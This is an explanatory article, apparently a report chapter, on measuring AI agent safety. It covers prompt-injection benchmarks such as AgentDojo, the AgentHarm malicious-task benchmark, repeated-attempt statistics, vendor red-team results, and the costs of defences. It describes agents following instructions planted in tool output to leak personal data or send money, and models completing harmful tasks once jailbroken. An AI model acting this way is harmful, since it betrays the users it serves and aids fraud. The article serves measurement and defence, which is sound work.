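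The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o reached 92% in the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. Attackers never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, and the rate may rise when a developer improves the model's tool use.

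### Users who ask for harm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents respond when the user is the attacker. The benchmark has 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variants with fewer details or an added hint bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight different tools, often in a particular order. The tools are harmless imitations, so an agent that complies doesn't send real emails or buy anything.

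In one fraud task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. Grading software checks whether the agent called the necessary tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. The agent gets partial credit for each check it passes, and the total is its harm score. Separately, a language model checks all the agent's messages for a refusal, because an agent may make several calls before it refuses.

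Andriushchenko and colleagues score both refusal and completed steps because neither measure is enough alone. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, may stop a model from refusing but leave it unable to complete the task, so counting only refusals would exaggerate the danger. A low harm score could come from either refusal or poor tool use. To tell these apart, they pair each harmful task with a harmless one on the same topic, such as writing to a consulate about a lost passport.

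| Model | Refusals | Harm score | Refusals with jailbreak | Harm score with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

Mistral Large 2 complied with harmful requests without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jailbreak removed most refusals with almost no loss of skill. The model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless counterparts.

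Many of the errors that lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm score were ordinary tool-use errors, such as inventing arguments and issuing calls in parallel when one depended on another. Training that corrects these errors makes a model more useful to all users, including malicious ones whose requests it fails to refuse.

Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. With the jailbreak and a higher sampling temperature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average harm score was 65.1%, but taking the highest score from five attempts at each task raised the average to 79.7%. For Mistral Large 2, it rose from 67.4% to 90.8%.

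AgentHarm's tasks are simpler than real crimes. Its user sends only one message, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would give in to persistent pressure. Liu and colleagues note that tests of malicious requests also don't cover legitimate tasks that an agent should abandon partway through.

### Misuse tests in 2026

Anthropic now tests its own models on malicious coding requests and on permitted ones that look similar, such as analysing the results of an authorised security test. There are 61 of each, and each model attempts every request ten times. A separate set of 112 malicious tasks involves operating a computer. These results exclude the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products:

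| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |

Opus 5 refused malicious coding requests least often and malicious computer tasks most often, so a refusal rate measured with one kind of tool is a poor guide to how a model behaves with others. In the coding tests, it was also the most helpful with permitted requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports the same pattern. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

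These tests count refusals and don't measure how well a model would carry out the harmful task. Anthropic measured that in simulated social media influence campaigns, run by a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training. The variant scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 on a voter suppression campaign, which the fully trained model refused to run. As in AgentHarm, the danger therefore depends heavily on whether the model keeps refusing.

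### How many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. The relevant figure is the pass@k described earlier, with a successful attack counted as a pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The gap at a hundred suggests that the attempts were not independent and that some scenarios resisted repeated attacks.

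The success of an attack also depends on the kind of tool. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack had a 17.8% chance of success. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark has 37 scenarios, with attacks that come from public competitions. AI developers helped to create it, as did two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic gives these results from September 2026:

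| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the conditions differed. The Claude models had Anthropic's standard filters switched on, including some that pass risky requests to an older model. Other companies' public services may or may not have had extra safeguards.

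OpenAI reports separate results for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in August 2026, and indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. The indirect rates for the Terra and Luna versions were 3.32% and 2.94%. These figures are shares of all attempts, so they do not measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed eventually, and they are not comparable with Anthropic's 15-attempt results.

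### Defences and their cost in completed tasks

One defence is to train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to give text from a tool no authority of its own. Because the same model still reads all of this text, training can make it follow planted instructions less often but cannot guarantee that it never will.

Strict ranking has a drawback when text from a tool includes instructions that the agent should follow, such as the set-up steps in a software project. An agent that ignored all instructions in such text would resist attacks but fail legitimate tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason.

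Debenedetti and colleagues tried simpler versions that need no training. They marked tool results as data in GPT-4o's prompt, or repeated the user's request after every tool call. To their surprise, many of the defences increased the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, presumably by emphasising the user's request. They doubt that repeating the request would work against an attacker who knew about it.

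Filters are separate classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. AgentDojo's filter stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection, so each false alarm made a task fail. False alarms were so frequent that the agent completed considerably fewer tasks even when there was no attack. Filters can also inspect the calls a model proposes. *StepGuard* uses a guard model to check each call before the tool runs, and measures task completion as well as attack success to detect excessive blocking.

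A harness can also require a person or another model to approve consequential calls. Anthropic's auto mode combines a filter on tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous calls, and an attack has to get past both. In a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none did with auto mode. The test counted only attacks, so it does not show how many legitimate calls auto mode would block. The approval checkpoint that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built for mistaken requests gives a rough idea of how much legitimate work such checks might prevent, since some models that used it left a fifth or more of the safe scenarios unfinished.

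The most restrictive designs prevent untrusted text from determining any of the model's actions. In AgentDojo's version, GPT-4o reads the user's request and selects the tools it will need before it sees any outside data. For a request to summarise emails, it might select only the tool that reads them. If one of those emails contains a planted instruction to send an email, the model has no tool to do it. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

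The method fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance. If the user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests, it can't know which tools it needs until it has read the email. The method also fails when the tools for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of AgentDojo's combinations of task and attack. For example, an agent paying a bill needs the payment tool, which it could also use to send money to the attacker.

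More elaborate designs have one model plan the calls while isolated models read the untrusted text and return only limited results. Even these designs can't stop a hotel listing from misleading the agent about which hotel is best, because the attack only changes an answer and needs no extra call.

With every defence in AgentDojo, GPT-4o's success rate on the user's tasks still fell by 15% to 20% under attack.

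### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A fixed set of attacks tests a model against methods attackers have already tried, but a real attacker can study a new defence and adapt to it. In AgentDojo, even choosing the best of four existing attacks for each combination raised the attack success rate by about another 10%.

Anthropic reports a larger effect with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trained one version against earlier Claude models, then a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reasoned before acting:

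| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much worse against the stronger one. A company that chose between them based on the earlier results would have picked the more vulnerable model, at least for these scenarios.

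The filter on tool results cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. But with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of them, compared with 38 without the filter. The filter therefore helps far more against an attacker who gets one or two tries than against one who can keep trying unnoticed.

These rates are probably higher than most real attackers would achieve, because Shade practised on the test scenarios themselves. Outsiders rarely know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failed attempts may expose them.

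Another safeguard, meant to prevent misuse by the user, caused most of Fable 5.1's weakness in this test by sending requests to a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. When a classifier flags a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on one of these requests, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, because the classifier decided which model received each one.
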